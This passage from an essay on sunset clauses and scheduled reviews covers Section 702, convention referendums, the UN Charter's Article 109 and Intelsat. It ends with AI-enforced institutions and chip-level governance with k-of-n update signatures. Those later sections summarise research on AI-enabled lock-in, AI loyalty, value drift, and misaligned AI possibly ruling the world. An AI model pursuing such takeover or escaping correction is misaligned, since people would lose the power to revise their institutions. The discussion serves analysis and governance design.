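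The next renewal of Section 702 was due in April 2026. Congress agreed only on short extensions, the last to 12 June. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, and Democrats refused to extend the law (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, 2026). Members of both parties voted against a temporary extension, and Section 702 expired. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had long demanded a warrant requirement, celebrated the expiry (McKinney, *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, 2026).

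The surveillance did not stop, because a transition clause keeps any order already issued in effect until it expires, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. In March, the special court had reportedly approved another year of collection, so companies must still hand over data. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a Brennan Center for Justice calculation that this obligation will probably last until 17 March 2027. After that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, so they could hardly continue on the same scale.

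The transition clause prevented a sudden loss of intelligence, but it also let Congress put off the decision. In November 2026 the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law. More than 25 civil society groups opposed adding it to the annual defence bill without a proper debate, and as of 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

Even after March, the law's expiry may not end the surveillance power. Shortly before the lapse, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. If the president could replace the expired law with such an order, the sunset clause would have removed Congress's restrictions but left much of the surveillance in place.

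### One senator and the cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had far more support than Section 702 but did no better at its deadline, expiring at the end of September 2025. It protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share information about cyberattacks with the government or one another. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes bipartisan support for a long renewal, and a House committee voted unanimously to extend the law to 2035.

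Rand Paul, the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the cyber threat-sharing law, refused to allow a long-term renewal unless it included an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Congress has kept the law alive through short extensions in government funding bills, so its renewal also depends on how spending disputes are resolved. It has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries were lobbying for protection until 2035.

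Paul could not have repealed a permanent law on his own. Because this law had a sunset clause, he could end it by blocking its renewal, or demand concessions in return for letting it continue. His concern about free speech may be reasonable, but it has little to do with whether companies should share warnings about hackers. Democrats won the Senate in November 2026, so he will lose the chair in January and the deadlock may end.

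The damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share such information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining. Those organisations would be hard to count, so the damage could be larger than it looks. One Senate bill would retroactively protect companies that kept sharing during a period when the law had lapsed, but it would not help those that needed information and didn't receive it.

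### Who gains when nobody acts

Sunset clauses can also lead to repeated lobbying. A group with a temporary tax break must lobby to renew it before every deadline, while a group with a permanent one has to defend it only if someone challenges it. Gersen sees an advantage in this, because lobbyists who expect to come back have more reason to tell legislators the truth. But legislators can use the deadlines to extract favours from groups that fear losing a benefit. Temporary laws are also cheaper to obtain, so smaller groups can afford to lobby for them. This makes lobbying more diverse, but may increase the total amount wasted on it.

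Frequent deadlines take up legislators' time too. Gersen cites a study in which expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 per cent of congressional committee chairs in 1992. If every law had a sunset clause, there would be too many renewals for most to receive much scrutiny. Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker support regular reauthorisation of the laws that give agencies their powers. But they resist putting an expiry date on every such power in a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, partly because people may have come to rely on a programme.

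A sunset clause helps revision most when a law gives officials a new power or a group a special privilege. The holders usually have the motive and the means to seek renewal, so it is fair to make them justify it. If they fail, other people return to rules they have already lived under. Surveillance powers and emergency decrees fit this description, provided that someone other than the holders decides on renewal.

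The case for a sunset clause is much weaker when a law protects many people from a few. Suppose a limit on pollution expires unless both chambers renew it. The factory owners need to win over only one chamber or one committee chairman, and they can do so without publicly defending pollution. The people who breathe the air may not know that the limit is about to end. The clause therefore favours the owners even if nobody has learned anything new about pollution. The same applies to election rules, since a governing party could let a guarantee of fair counting lapse without voting against it.

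Letting a law expire also doesn't undo what happened while it was in force, and passing it again may not undo what happened after it lapsed. Americans kept the assault weapons they bought after the federal ban expired in September 2004, and a new ban that exempted existing guns, as the old one did, would leave those in private hands. If a lapse could cause permanent harm, a better default is to keep the law in force until legislators vote to repeal it.

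Drafters can keep a law's expiry date and still make it harder for legislators to end the law by doing nothing. In 1979 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed regular reviews of federal agencies in which the president would send recommendations to Congress. If the responsible committees did not act within a year, each chamber would have to vote on the recommendations. Congress never adopted the plan. A similar rule for expiring laws would have prevented Paul from blocking a vote on the cybersecurity act. It might not have saved the assault weapons ban, since the House could still have voted against renewal, but its members would have had to do so on the record.

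## Scheduled reviews and interim agreements

Under Kennedy's plan, Congress would have had to vote on changes to federal agencies, but the agencies would have carried on if it rejected them. A scheduled review similarly requires people to reconsider an institution at a set time, but lets the institution continue if they can't agree.

A law that only one of two chambers supports would expire under a sunset clause but survive a scheduled review. A review therefore avoids the interregnum that Madison feared, but a minority can still block change as easily as before.

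A review can change whether a reform reaches a vote. Suppose a reform has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a vote in any decade and would pass half the time if it did. Its chance of passing within the decade is 5 per cent, and a review that guarantees a vote raises this to 50 per cent. But if the reform would reach a vote anyway and one member could then veto it, the review makes no difference.

### Fourteen states that must ask their voters

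State legislators have little reason to call a constitutional convention, since it might take away some of their power. Fourteen American states try to bypass the legislature by requiring a regular referendum on whether to hold a convention.

| Interval | States |
|---|---|
| 10 years | Alaska, Hawaii, Iowa, New Hampshire, Rhode Island |
| 16 years | Michigan |
| 20 years | Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Missouri, Montana, New York, Ohio, Oklahoma |

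The most common interval is close to the 19 years that Jefferson calculated for a generation.

Voters nearly always refuse to call a constitutional convention. In 2017, 83 per cent of New Yorkers who answered the question voted against one, as did about 70 per cent of Alaskans in 2022 and 62 per cent of Rhode Islanders in 2024. Michigan's voters also rejected a convention on 3 November 2026, a result Arney (2026) called a loud "no" in *Constitutional convention fails, Money Out of Politics approved*. House (2026) notes in *Michigan elections* that they have repeatedly turned down a rewrite of their 63-year-old constitution. The question won't return until 2042.

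The last convention to result from one of these periodic votes met in Rhode Island in 1986, two years after voters approved it. It put 14 questions on the ballot, and voters accepted eight, including one that required an independent ethics commission with authority over legislators. None of the more than 30 periodic votes held in the 14 states since then has led to another convention.

Some of those failures came from the counting rules. In Hawaii in 1996, 163,869 people voted for a convention and 160,153 against, but the state's Supreme Court counted about 45,000 blank ballots as votes against. In Maryland in 2010, 54 per cent of those who answered the question said yes, but the proposal failed there too because the state requires a majority of everyone who votes in the election.

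Officials can also ignore the schedule or the result. Oklahoma's constitution requires the question at least every 20 years, but legislators haven't put it to voters since 1970. Iowans approved a convention in 1920, but their legislature never called it. New Yorkers approved one in 1886 by about 575,000 votes to 31,000, but the governor and the legislature quarrelled over how to choose the delegates, and the convention didn't meet until 1894. Those delegates then rewrote the procedure so that a yes vote leads automatically to an election of delegates and a fixed opening date. This automatic procedure is probably the most useful lesson from the American experience, because it means a convention doesn't depend on the people it might weaken.

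The heavy defeats are harder to interpret. Voters may be content, or they may have easier ways to get what they want. Michigan's voters approved limits on political contributions from utilities and government contractors on the same day they rejected a convention. A convention also opens the whole constitution to change, so a voter who wants one change has to risk the rest on delegates not yet elected. In New York, the opponents in 2017 ranged from trade unions and Planned Parenthood to gun owners' groups, and each feared losing something different.

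Florida avoids this problem by having a commission write specific amendments. Every 20 years, 37 people, nearly all appointed by the governor, legislative leaders and the chief justice, meet and put their proposals directly on the ballot. Voters rejected all eight in 1978, approved eight of nine in 1998 and approved all seven that reached them in 2018. The commissioners can abuse this power by bundling unrelated measures. One of the 2018 amendments banned both offshore oil drilling and indoor vaping, so voters couldn't accept one without the other. Still, Florida's record suggests that voters in other states object more to an open-ended convention than to change.

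### The Councils of Censors

Two early American constitutions gave periodic reviews to an elected body. Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 required voters to elect a Council of Censors every seven years, with two members from each county and city. The censors had to investigate whether the government had respected the constitution, collected taxes fairly and carried out the laws. They could summon witnesses, censure officials publicly and recommend the repeal of laws. If two-thirds of them saw an absolute need to amend the constitution, they could call a convention, but they had to publish the proposed amendments at least six months before voters chose its delegates.

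Pennsylvania's Council of Censors met only once, in 1783 and 1784. Opponents of the constitution had a majority at first but not the two-thirds needed to call a convention. When the council reconvened after a recess, defenders of the constitution had gained control, and they decided no convention was necessary. In 1789, a year before the next council was due, the state assembly called a convention itself, although the constitution gave that power only to the censors. The new constitution of 1790 did not include the council.

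Madison used the episode in *Federalist No. 50* as evidence against periodic reviews. He observed that several censors had held high office during the years they were investigating, so they were judging their own conduct. They also split into the same two camps on every question, even unrelated ones. He had never heard of the council's constitutional rulings changing what the legislature did.

Vermont copied the institution in 1777 and kept it for more than 80 years. Its 13 censors could not be serving legislators or members of the governor's council, which avoided one of the problems Madison later complained about. Thirteen councils called ten conventions, six of which changed the constitution. The most important change came in 1836. Vermont's legislature had a single chamber, in which every town had one vote regardless of size. After legislators failed to agree on a governor in 1835, a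 convention voted 116 to 113 to add a Senate with seats allocated by population. The last convention, in 1870, abolished the Council of Censors and let legislators propose amendments themselves, though only once every ten years.

Vermont's censors did shift power, so Madison's objections don't defeat periodic review in general. Two-thirds of the censors could call a convention to consider a specific amendment, and the convention could adopt it without anyone else's consent. But seven of the 13 councils either called no convention or called one that adopted nothing, so a reformer might have had to wait through several councils for an amendment.

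### The promise made at San Francisco

The most consequential review that never took place was that of the United Nations Charter. Fifty countries met in San Francisco in April 1945 to complete the Charter. The draft gave five of them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France) permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto over all its decisions except procedural ones. Many of the other countries objected fiercely.

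The smaller countries had little power to resist the veto. According to van der Merwe and Hadshar, in *Research note on the UN Charter*, the great powers could also veto changes to the draft, and the United States Congress had made clear that it would not join an organisation without a veto. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, ripped up a copy of the Charter in front of the smaller countries' delegates and told them that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have torn up the Charter.

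The compromise was Article 109, which provides for a conference to review the Charter. John Foster Dulles, another American delegate, later said the smaller countries had accepted the Charter only because they were assured of "an opportunity to review it in the light of experience", as Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* recounts.

In Article 109, the smaller countries secured an easier vote on whether to hold a conference, but no guarantee that it would pass. Campaigners now describe the article as a promise to hold a conference within ten years, which overstates it. Calling a conference ordinarily takes two-thirds of the General Assembly, where every country has one vote, and a fixed number of Security Council members. If no conference had met by the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, the question would go on the agenda automatically, and the Assembly could then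 call one by simple majority with the support of any seven of the Council's 11 members.

They won that vote in November 1955, when the Assembly decided that a conference "shall be held at an appropriate time". The Security Council agreed the next month, although the Soviet Union voted against. The decision set no date, and Bellion-Jourdan (2026), in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, calls the wording a diplomatic way of recording that countries did not agree to go ahead. The Assembly appointed a committee to choose a time and place, on the understanding that the conference needed "auspicious international circumstances". The committee never found such circumstances during the Cold War, so it kept recommending delay, and the Assembly kept accepting the recommendation. The committee last met in September 1967, and no conference has ever been held.

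### Why all five must still agree

A conference would probably not have removed the veto, even if it had met on time. Under Article 109, a change recommended by two-thirds of the conference takes effect only when two-thirds of the UN's members (129 of today's 193) have ratified it, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council". Any of the five could therefore block a change by refusing to ratify it, even after years of negotiation. The ordinary amendment procedure, in Article 108, also requires all five to ratify.

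Permanent members sometimes accept changes they have opposed. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15 and the UN's Economic and Social Council from 18 to 27. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five had ratified the change by August 1965. According to Ryan's *Reviewing the UN Charter* (2026), they apparently reconsidered because decolonisation had transformed the UN's membership. Ryan adds that the enlargement left the veto untouched. The change was made under Article 108, without a scheduled review, so it may be evidence that a changed membership influences permanent members, but not that Article 109 does.

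### The campaign at the end of 2026

Interest in a conference has revived in the past two years. The leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa called for one in November 2024. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Article 109 coalition launches at UNGA* (2025) announced the launch in September 2025 of the Article 109 Coalition, a civil society group supported by a Swedish foundation. Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed the plan that month. In 2026, a forum of former heads of government also backed it, according to the Article 109 Coalition's *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid* (2026). The Arab Parliament did the same in October, Al-Dostor (2026) reported. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the General Assembly in September that the Charter should be reviewed.

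This is still a long way from 129 votes. Truthdig reports that 148 countries called for UN reform at the Assembly's 2025 session, but a country can want reform without wanting to reopen the Charter. By early December 2026 the Assembly had not voted to call a conference. The campaign aims for a resolution calling the conference in 2027 and the conference itself in 2030, according to the Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter*.

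Calling a conference now takes two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine of the Security Council's 15 members, so the five permanent members can't veto it. If all five voted against, the campaign would need nine of the ten elected members. Heba Aly, the coalition's director, describes this as "very much within reach" in CIVICUS's *GLOBAL GOVERNANCE* (2026). That seems optimistic for the Council vote unless some permanent members support the conference or at least don't press others to oppose it.

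Some governments fear that a conference would weaken existing commitments on human rights and gender equality. Aly replies that attempts to roll these back have never won two-thirds of the Assembly, the share needed to change the Charter. Ryan agrees that the thresholds make a harmful amendment unlikely but points out that they wouldn't stop a conference from issuing harmful, nonbinding declarations.

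Ryan argues for a conference because of what it could do without the consent of the five permanent Security Council members. Governments could adopt shared interpretations of the Charter, for example by reaffirming a neglected rule that a country involved in a dispute must abstain from some Council votes about it. They could also build on a 2022 decision that requires the General Assembly to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. These steps may be worth the effort because they would make obstruction more embarrassing, but they would do little to restrain a government willing to accept the embarrassment.

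Bellion-Jourdan thinks campaigners should focus on how countries negotiate, and suggests confidential meetings without nameplates, small randomly selected groups, and games that simulate the conference. Any member country can also ask the Secretary-General to revive the dormant committee, according to its chairman in 1967. Better meetings might help countries find compromises they had overlooked, but a permanent member that fully understands everyone's interests may still prefer to keep its veto.

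### Intelsat's interim agreement

An interim agreement is a founding agreement that commits its parties to negotiate a replacement later. The best example is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) recounts its history and proposes it as a model for an international AGI project.

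In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead in communications satellites and wanted a global system quickly, to gain a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries. Members invested money, paid to use the satellites, and shared the returns and the technical information. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

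Votes depended on each country's expected use, estimated from its international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent. New members could take up to 17 per cent between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, but the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. (These figures don't quite fit together, since 83 per cent of 60.1 is only 49.9. Other histories of Intelsat put the starting share at 61 per cent, which does fit.)

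The United States could therefore block any decision, but it needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote to pass fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points together, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the additional votes required fell to 8.5 points for matters such as budgets, contracts and launches. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

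The other countries accepted this arrangement because it was temporary. The interim agreements required Intelsat's governing committee to report on the alternatives, and required the United States to convene a conference on a permanent replacement. The committee reported in December 1968, and the conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969. If the talks had failed, the interim agreements would have stayed in force, as the UN Charter did.

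The negotiations took more than two years. A preparatory committee narrowed the competing proposals, and in 1970 Japan and Australia offered a compromise that became the basis for a draft. Delegates agreed the text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much of the system Americans used, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat over a transition that lasted until 1979. It also set out a procedure for members to establish separate satellite systems, although the United States had wanted to keep prohibiting them.

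The United States also lost its veto over daily business. On the new board, most important decisions needed two-thirds of the weighted votes, but a decision could also pass if all but three members agreed, however many votes those three held. The United States, the largest member, therefore could not pass or block a decision without allies.

### The treaty that members made permanent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, had a different kind of scheduled review. Most of its members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five countries allowed to keep them, the permanent members of the Security Council, promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Several governments had been unwilling to give up the bomb permanently in return for a promise of negotiations. The treaty therefore required a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of members would decide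 whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

That conference met on time, in New York in April 1995. The nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension, while Indonesia and some other countries preferred a series of 25-year terms, which would have let members reconsider the treaty at the end of each. By early May a majority of members, more than 100 of the 178, had sponsored a proposal for indefinite extension. The conference adopted it without a vote on 11 May.

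In return, the members without nuclear weapons obtained a stronger process for the treaty's five-yearly reviews, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The principles set a target of 1996 for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Diplomats completed the test ban treaty that year, but it has still not entered into force. The Middle East zone has not been created. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty remained in force.

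The 1995 conference extended the treaty indefinitely, so its members gave up the power to decide later whether to renew it. This wasn't necessarily a mistake. Many members wanted the treaty mainly to stop their neighbours from building bombs, and they feared that a fixed term would encourage those neighbours to prepare for the treaty's end. But the members without nuclear weapons gave up a vote that the nuclear powers needed, and in return they got commitments that the nuclear powers could neglect.

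### Why Intelsat's review moved power

Part of the explanation is that the United States had a duty to convene Intelsat's conference, whereas the UN's members had to agree on a date for theirs and could postpone that decision for ever. But a guaranteed meeting can't be the whole explanation, because the treaty conference of 1995 also met on schedule and left the nuclear powers' privileges as they were.

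The United States also had a veto at the Intelsat talks. The new agreement needed acceptance by two-thirds of the members, who also had to hold two-thirds of the votes under the old rules, and the American share alone was enough to block it. The permanent members of the Security Council had the same power in 1955. In both cases, the existing rules would have stayed in place if negotiations had failed.

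The difference was in how much a member could lose by refusing. Suppose the existing rules are worth 60 to the strongest member and the proposed ones are worth 45. If it can refuse and keep the existing rules, it will. But suppose there is a probability *p* that the other members stop cooperating after a refusal, which leaves the institution worth 20 to the strongest member. Refusing is then worth 60 − 40*p* on average, so the strongest member does better to accept the reform if *p* is above 0.375.

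The United States had reasons to think *p* was substantial. A satellite link needs a ground station at each end, and the stations abroad depended on the consent of foreign governments. In 1964 the Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. By 1971 France and West Germany were building a communications satellite, and the Soviet Union had launched a rival organisation, Intersputnik. The project was also meant to win over other countries, and imposing American control would have defeated that purpose. Forethought adds that the Americans had expected from the start to lose their dominant position and accepted this in return for a quick agreement. By the time they lost it, they had their global network and had used it to broadcast the moon landing.

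Nobody could put the permanent members in that position. A country that left the UN in protest at the veto would lose its own seat and gain nothing, and there was no rival Security Council to join. In 1995 the nuclear powers did need the other members' votes, but a threat to let the treaty lapse would have frightened many of those members more than it frightened the nuclear powers, because they had more to lose if it lapsed.

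The stakes also matter, because losing control of a telephone network is much easier to accept than losing a veto over war. If Intelsat's satellites had been weapons, its review might have failed, as Article 109's did. Intelsat is also only one success, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

Founders who can't count on a credible threat to leave could instead make delay worse for the member that the interim terms favour. For example, an interim agreement might cut the largest member's voting share by two points for every year that passes after the deadline without a replacement. Starting from 60.1 per cent, that member would lose its majority with the sixth cut. It might accept such a clause at the founding, when it wants a quick agreement and the deadline is far away. But the other members would then gain by stalling, so the cuts would have to stop at a share they didn't greatly prefer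 to a negotiated one.

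## What changes when machines enforce the rules

The United States gave up control of Intelsat partly because the network depended on ground stations in other countries. Rulers likewise depend on soldiers, judges and tax collectors, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could end this dependence. An institution staffed by AI systems could pursue its founders' aims for millions of years if it could preserve those aims, keep its staff loyal and suppress its rivals.

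### Preserved aims, loyal staff and no rivals

A written constitution records little of what its authors thought, so later readers have to guess how it applies to cases the authors never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues expect that founders could instead store whole minds, such as digital copies of human brains or AI systems that had discussed many hard cases with the founders. Officials facing a new dilemma could then start up a stored mind and ask for its judgment.

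Digital records need not decay either. Suppose an archive holds nine copies of every digit, and each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The formula for the council of nine gives a chance of about one in 80 million that five or more copies are wrong, so the majority is almost always right.

Loyalty is harder to secure. Human officials always have other desires, such as status or survival. Developers could test an AI system in many simulated emergencies, examine its internal computations and copy only the systems that passed. But nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably adopt its developers' aims, which researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version of this problem would be enough for lock-in. The systems would not have to be much more capable than people, and small mismatches with the founders' values might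 not matter. An institution without serious competitors could also use slow and expensive safety methods.

To reach that position, the institution would need the backing of most of the world's economic and military power. It could then keep copies of everything it needed around the world, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest it might have to prevent only a few things, such as weapons of mass destruction, a rival of similar strength and unauthorised departures into space. At the extreme, it could assign an AI system to watch every person. In 2022, hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour.

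All of this concerns what would be possible. Finnveden and colleagues say much less about whether anyone would do it.

### How far AI removes the old sources of instability

Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why past governments fell or changed course, without claiming that the list is complete. AI would remove some of these reasons much more thoroughly than others.

AGI would do least to protect a regime from foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Such pressure would end only under something like a world government. AGI might make one easier to establish, because countries could jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise that none could later abandon. But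 they would still have to agree on the compromise, and until they did, each could interfere with the others.

AI officials would not age or die, and better medicine might stop human leaders from ageing too. It is unclear how much this matters. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most lose power for other reasons.

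New technology has often favoured new values. Farming led people to live in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. This source of change would end if people had invented everything important. It might end sooner under a dominant institution, because no invention would be likely to help a weak faction overtake it. Finnveden and colleagues describe one exception, an institution that wants to stay in power, obey its citizens and leave their beliefs alone. If a new technology led the citizens to want a different institution, the existing one would have to give up one of those aims.

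AI would make the most difference to internal rebellion. A coup needs soldiers to help it, or at least not to stop it. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the hardliners' coup collapsed within days. Loyal AI soldiers would have obeyed whoever controlled them. A popular uprising could start without the army's support, but it would have little chance against a government with overwhelming force. Finnveden and colleagues point out that such a government could still let people change the system by voting. Citizens would then depend on that vote, because they would have no other way to remove the government.

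### Value drift and other doubts

Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about preserving information and resisting disruption are solid, although they are unsure whether hackers could cause worldwide damage in a highly centralised world. They are less certain that AI systems would stay loyal, because they cannot rule out everything that might change a system's goals.

AI officials would have to keep learning in order to do their jobs. New facts and skills might change their aims, especially if their values were spread through the rest of their thinking, as people's seem to be. Storing many identical copies would not prevent this value drift, because it can happen even when every computer works correctly.

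An institution could limit drift in its AI systems by frequently resetting them to a tested state. It could also have less-informed copies supervise the more experienced ones, or brief several fresh copies in different ways and follow the majority. Majority voting would remove random drift, but it wouldn't help if every copy found the same new argument persuasive. An institution that feared drift enough could stop its AI systems from hearing the argument, or even halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

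This is the most worrying part of the argument for people who want institutions to stay revisable, because a point that persuades every copy may be correct. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would suppress changes that come from reflection as well as accidental ones, but they hope few institutions would refuse to reflect.

Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They expect that misaligned AI systems would probably end up ruling the world if developers failed to solve the alignment problem, so failure wouldn't preserve the familiar sources of change either.

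### Formal procedures would have to do more

Much major change to written constitutions has happened without formal amendment, and AI officials could block each informal route. The Japanese cabinet could reinterpret Article 9 in 2014 partly because the article's drafters were not there to object. A stored AI that had learned their intentions could have rejected the new reading. AI officials would also keep applying rules that human officials would have stopped enforcing, and they would not break rules in an emergency. If they controlled the army and the treasury, nobody could replace the constitution without their help.

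Traffic law shows the same effect on a small scale. In 2022, American regulators had Tesla recall driving software that let cars roll through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers regularly do this, and police can choose to overlook it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier use the case in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) to argue that perfect enforcement could "calcify existing laws", since many laws are tolerable only because officials apply them flexibly. They add that automatic enforcement could also help by exposing badly written laws and putting pressure on legislators to reform them.

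That benefit depends on legislators being able to act. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that they will repeal a bad rule and a 4 per cent chance that officials will stop applying it. The rule then lasts about 20 years on average. If machines apply every rule until someone repeals it, the average rises to 100 years. The average would return to 20 years only if repeal became five times as likely.

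Losing informal change would have advantages too. AI officials who followed the text of the Honduran constitution would not have let Juan Orlando Hernández run for a second term. But strict enforcement helps only where the text is right, so people who hand enforcement to machines should make it easier to fix ordinary mistakes by amendment than they would if humans enforced the rules. They also have to make sure the machines will carry out any valid amendment, including one that reduces the machines' role.

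### An amendment rule inside a chip

The most detailed design for such a rule is a proposal to govern AI chips, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). It would put each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the chip's work. This processor could produce evidence of how people had used the chip, or it could enforce rules itself. For example, it might block any training run that used more than a certain amount of computing power unless the model passed safety tests. Petrie and colleagues thought early versions might support only fairly simple rules.

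Nobody knows which rules AI will need in ten years, so authorised people must be able to update them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes k-of-n authorisation, in which a processor would hold a list of *n* authorised signatories and install an update if at least *k* of them had provided valid digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

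This is an amendment threshold. If an update needs seven of ten signatures, any four signatories can block it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the number needed to block as *n* − *k*, where *k* of *n* signatures are required, but this is one too few, since three signatories can't stop the other seven. The threshold could also vary with the subject, as it does in South Africa's constitution. Changing the whole system might take a supermajority, while adjusting a number within a fixed range might take fewer signatures.

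Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto, because without one the others could write rules that targeted a single country's chips or models. Updates would then need every major power's signature, much as amendments to the Articles of Confederation needed every state's approval. Smaller countries might share a single signature as a bloc. Unanimity would protect users from politically motivated rules, but it would also let the government least worried about AI decide how strict the rules could be.

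A chip would also apply the rules about who may vote much more literally than a human institution does. The UN Charter still names the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as permanent members of the Security Council. Beijing's government took over the Chinese seat in 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet one in 1991, both without an amendment. A chip would keep accepting signatures from whoever held the old key. If a government collapsed or lost its key, the other governments could replace it only through a procedure the designers had included.

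### When the signatories cannot agree

Aarne and Petrie would make each update expire after a set period, perhaps three months, to ensure that users install the latest rules. This works like a sunset clause, so much depends on what happens when an update expires.

| What happens at expiry | Closest legal arrangement | Who gains by refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|
| The chip stops working | A sunset clause with no earlier law to fall back on | Anyone who can bear a shutdown better than the others |
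| A majority may extend the current rules | A scheduled review | Those who prefer the current rules |
| The chip returns to a fixed set of basic rules | A sunset clause that revives an earlier law | Those who prefer the basic rules |

In the simplest design that Aarne and Petrie consider workable, changing the rules takes every approver's signature, but a majority can extend the existing ones. One country therefore can't shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign an extension. With only three approvers, though, any two could threaten a shutdown to win concessions from the third. Letting any single approver extend the rules would remove that threat, but one country could then keep using old rules after agreeing to stricter ones. Aarne and Petrie add that some people might welcome a veto over all AI development, since the risks of AI could affect everyone.

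Petrie and colleagues compare the fixed set of basic rules to a bill of rights. It might always allow small computations and specific programs that the authorities had already approved as safe. The disadvantage is that nobody could reliably make users update these rules, so they would be unamendable in practice, and a mistake in them might last as long as the chips did. They warn that permanently approving an AI model is similarly risky, because people may discover its dangers only after years of use.

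### Changing who may sign

An update could also change *k* or the list of signatories. Alf Ross thought this kind of change illogical, since the new rule takes its authority from the rule it replaces. Software can handle such a change because the processor checks each update against the rule in force when the update arrives, and does not recheck earlier updates under the new rule. Hart described legal systems in much the same way, saying that the old and new rules are never in force together.

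The practical danger is more serious than the logical one. Petrie and Aarne's short sample program applies the same signature threshold, *k*, to every update. If *k* is six and there are nine signatories, any six could remove the other three with one update and make all later decisions themselves. A court might hold that such a change went beyond the amendment power, as India's Supreme Court has held of some constitutional amendments, but a processor would only count the signatures. Designers should therefore set a higher threshold for changing the signatories or any threshold, including this higher one.

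The original idea for these chips would also have limited what future rules could contain, for instance by ruling out any update that required chips to report on their users. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably not feasible in early versions. Programmers would have to define a forbidden rule precisely enough for a machine to recognise it, then put the definition in a layer of software that nobody could update. Germany's constitution can protect something as vague as human dignity because judges decide what it means in each case. A chip has no judges to interpret its definition, so the definition would have to be right from the start. Petrie and colleagues add that the people with power to set the rules might not choose to limit themselves.

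### Rules that only loosen and commitments that expire

A limit that allows rules only to become more permissive, which Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet, would be relatively easy to build. Designers could make updates optional, since users would install only those that gave them more freedom. Tunisia's 2014 constitution similarly allowed amendments to add human rights but not to undermine existing ones.

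With a ratchet, the signatories can relax a rule that proves too strict, but they can't tighten one that proves too weak. Aarne and Petrie therefore think a ratchet would often be unsuitable, because governments may want to start with loose rules and add restrictions as evidence of danger appears. They can imagine using one after a major AI accident, when governments might ban all large computations on the new chips, then permit particular kinds as they learned which were safe. Even then, better methods might eventually let developers build something dangerous with less computing power than the original limit covered. Because a mistaken permission can't be reversed, it makes sense to set a very high threshold for approving one.

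Chips could also enforce fixed-term commitments, in which an owner accepts certain rules and cannot remove them before the term ends. Other people could check that the commitment was in place. Two rival countries could each commit their chips on condition that the other did the same. To build trust, they could take turns committing a few chips at a time. Petrie and colleagues suggest renewing a commitment well before it ends. If each country makes a 12-month commitment and renews it after six months, the other always has at least six months' warning of a withdrawal.

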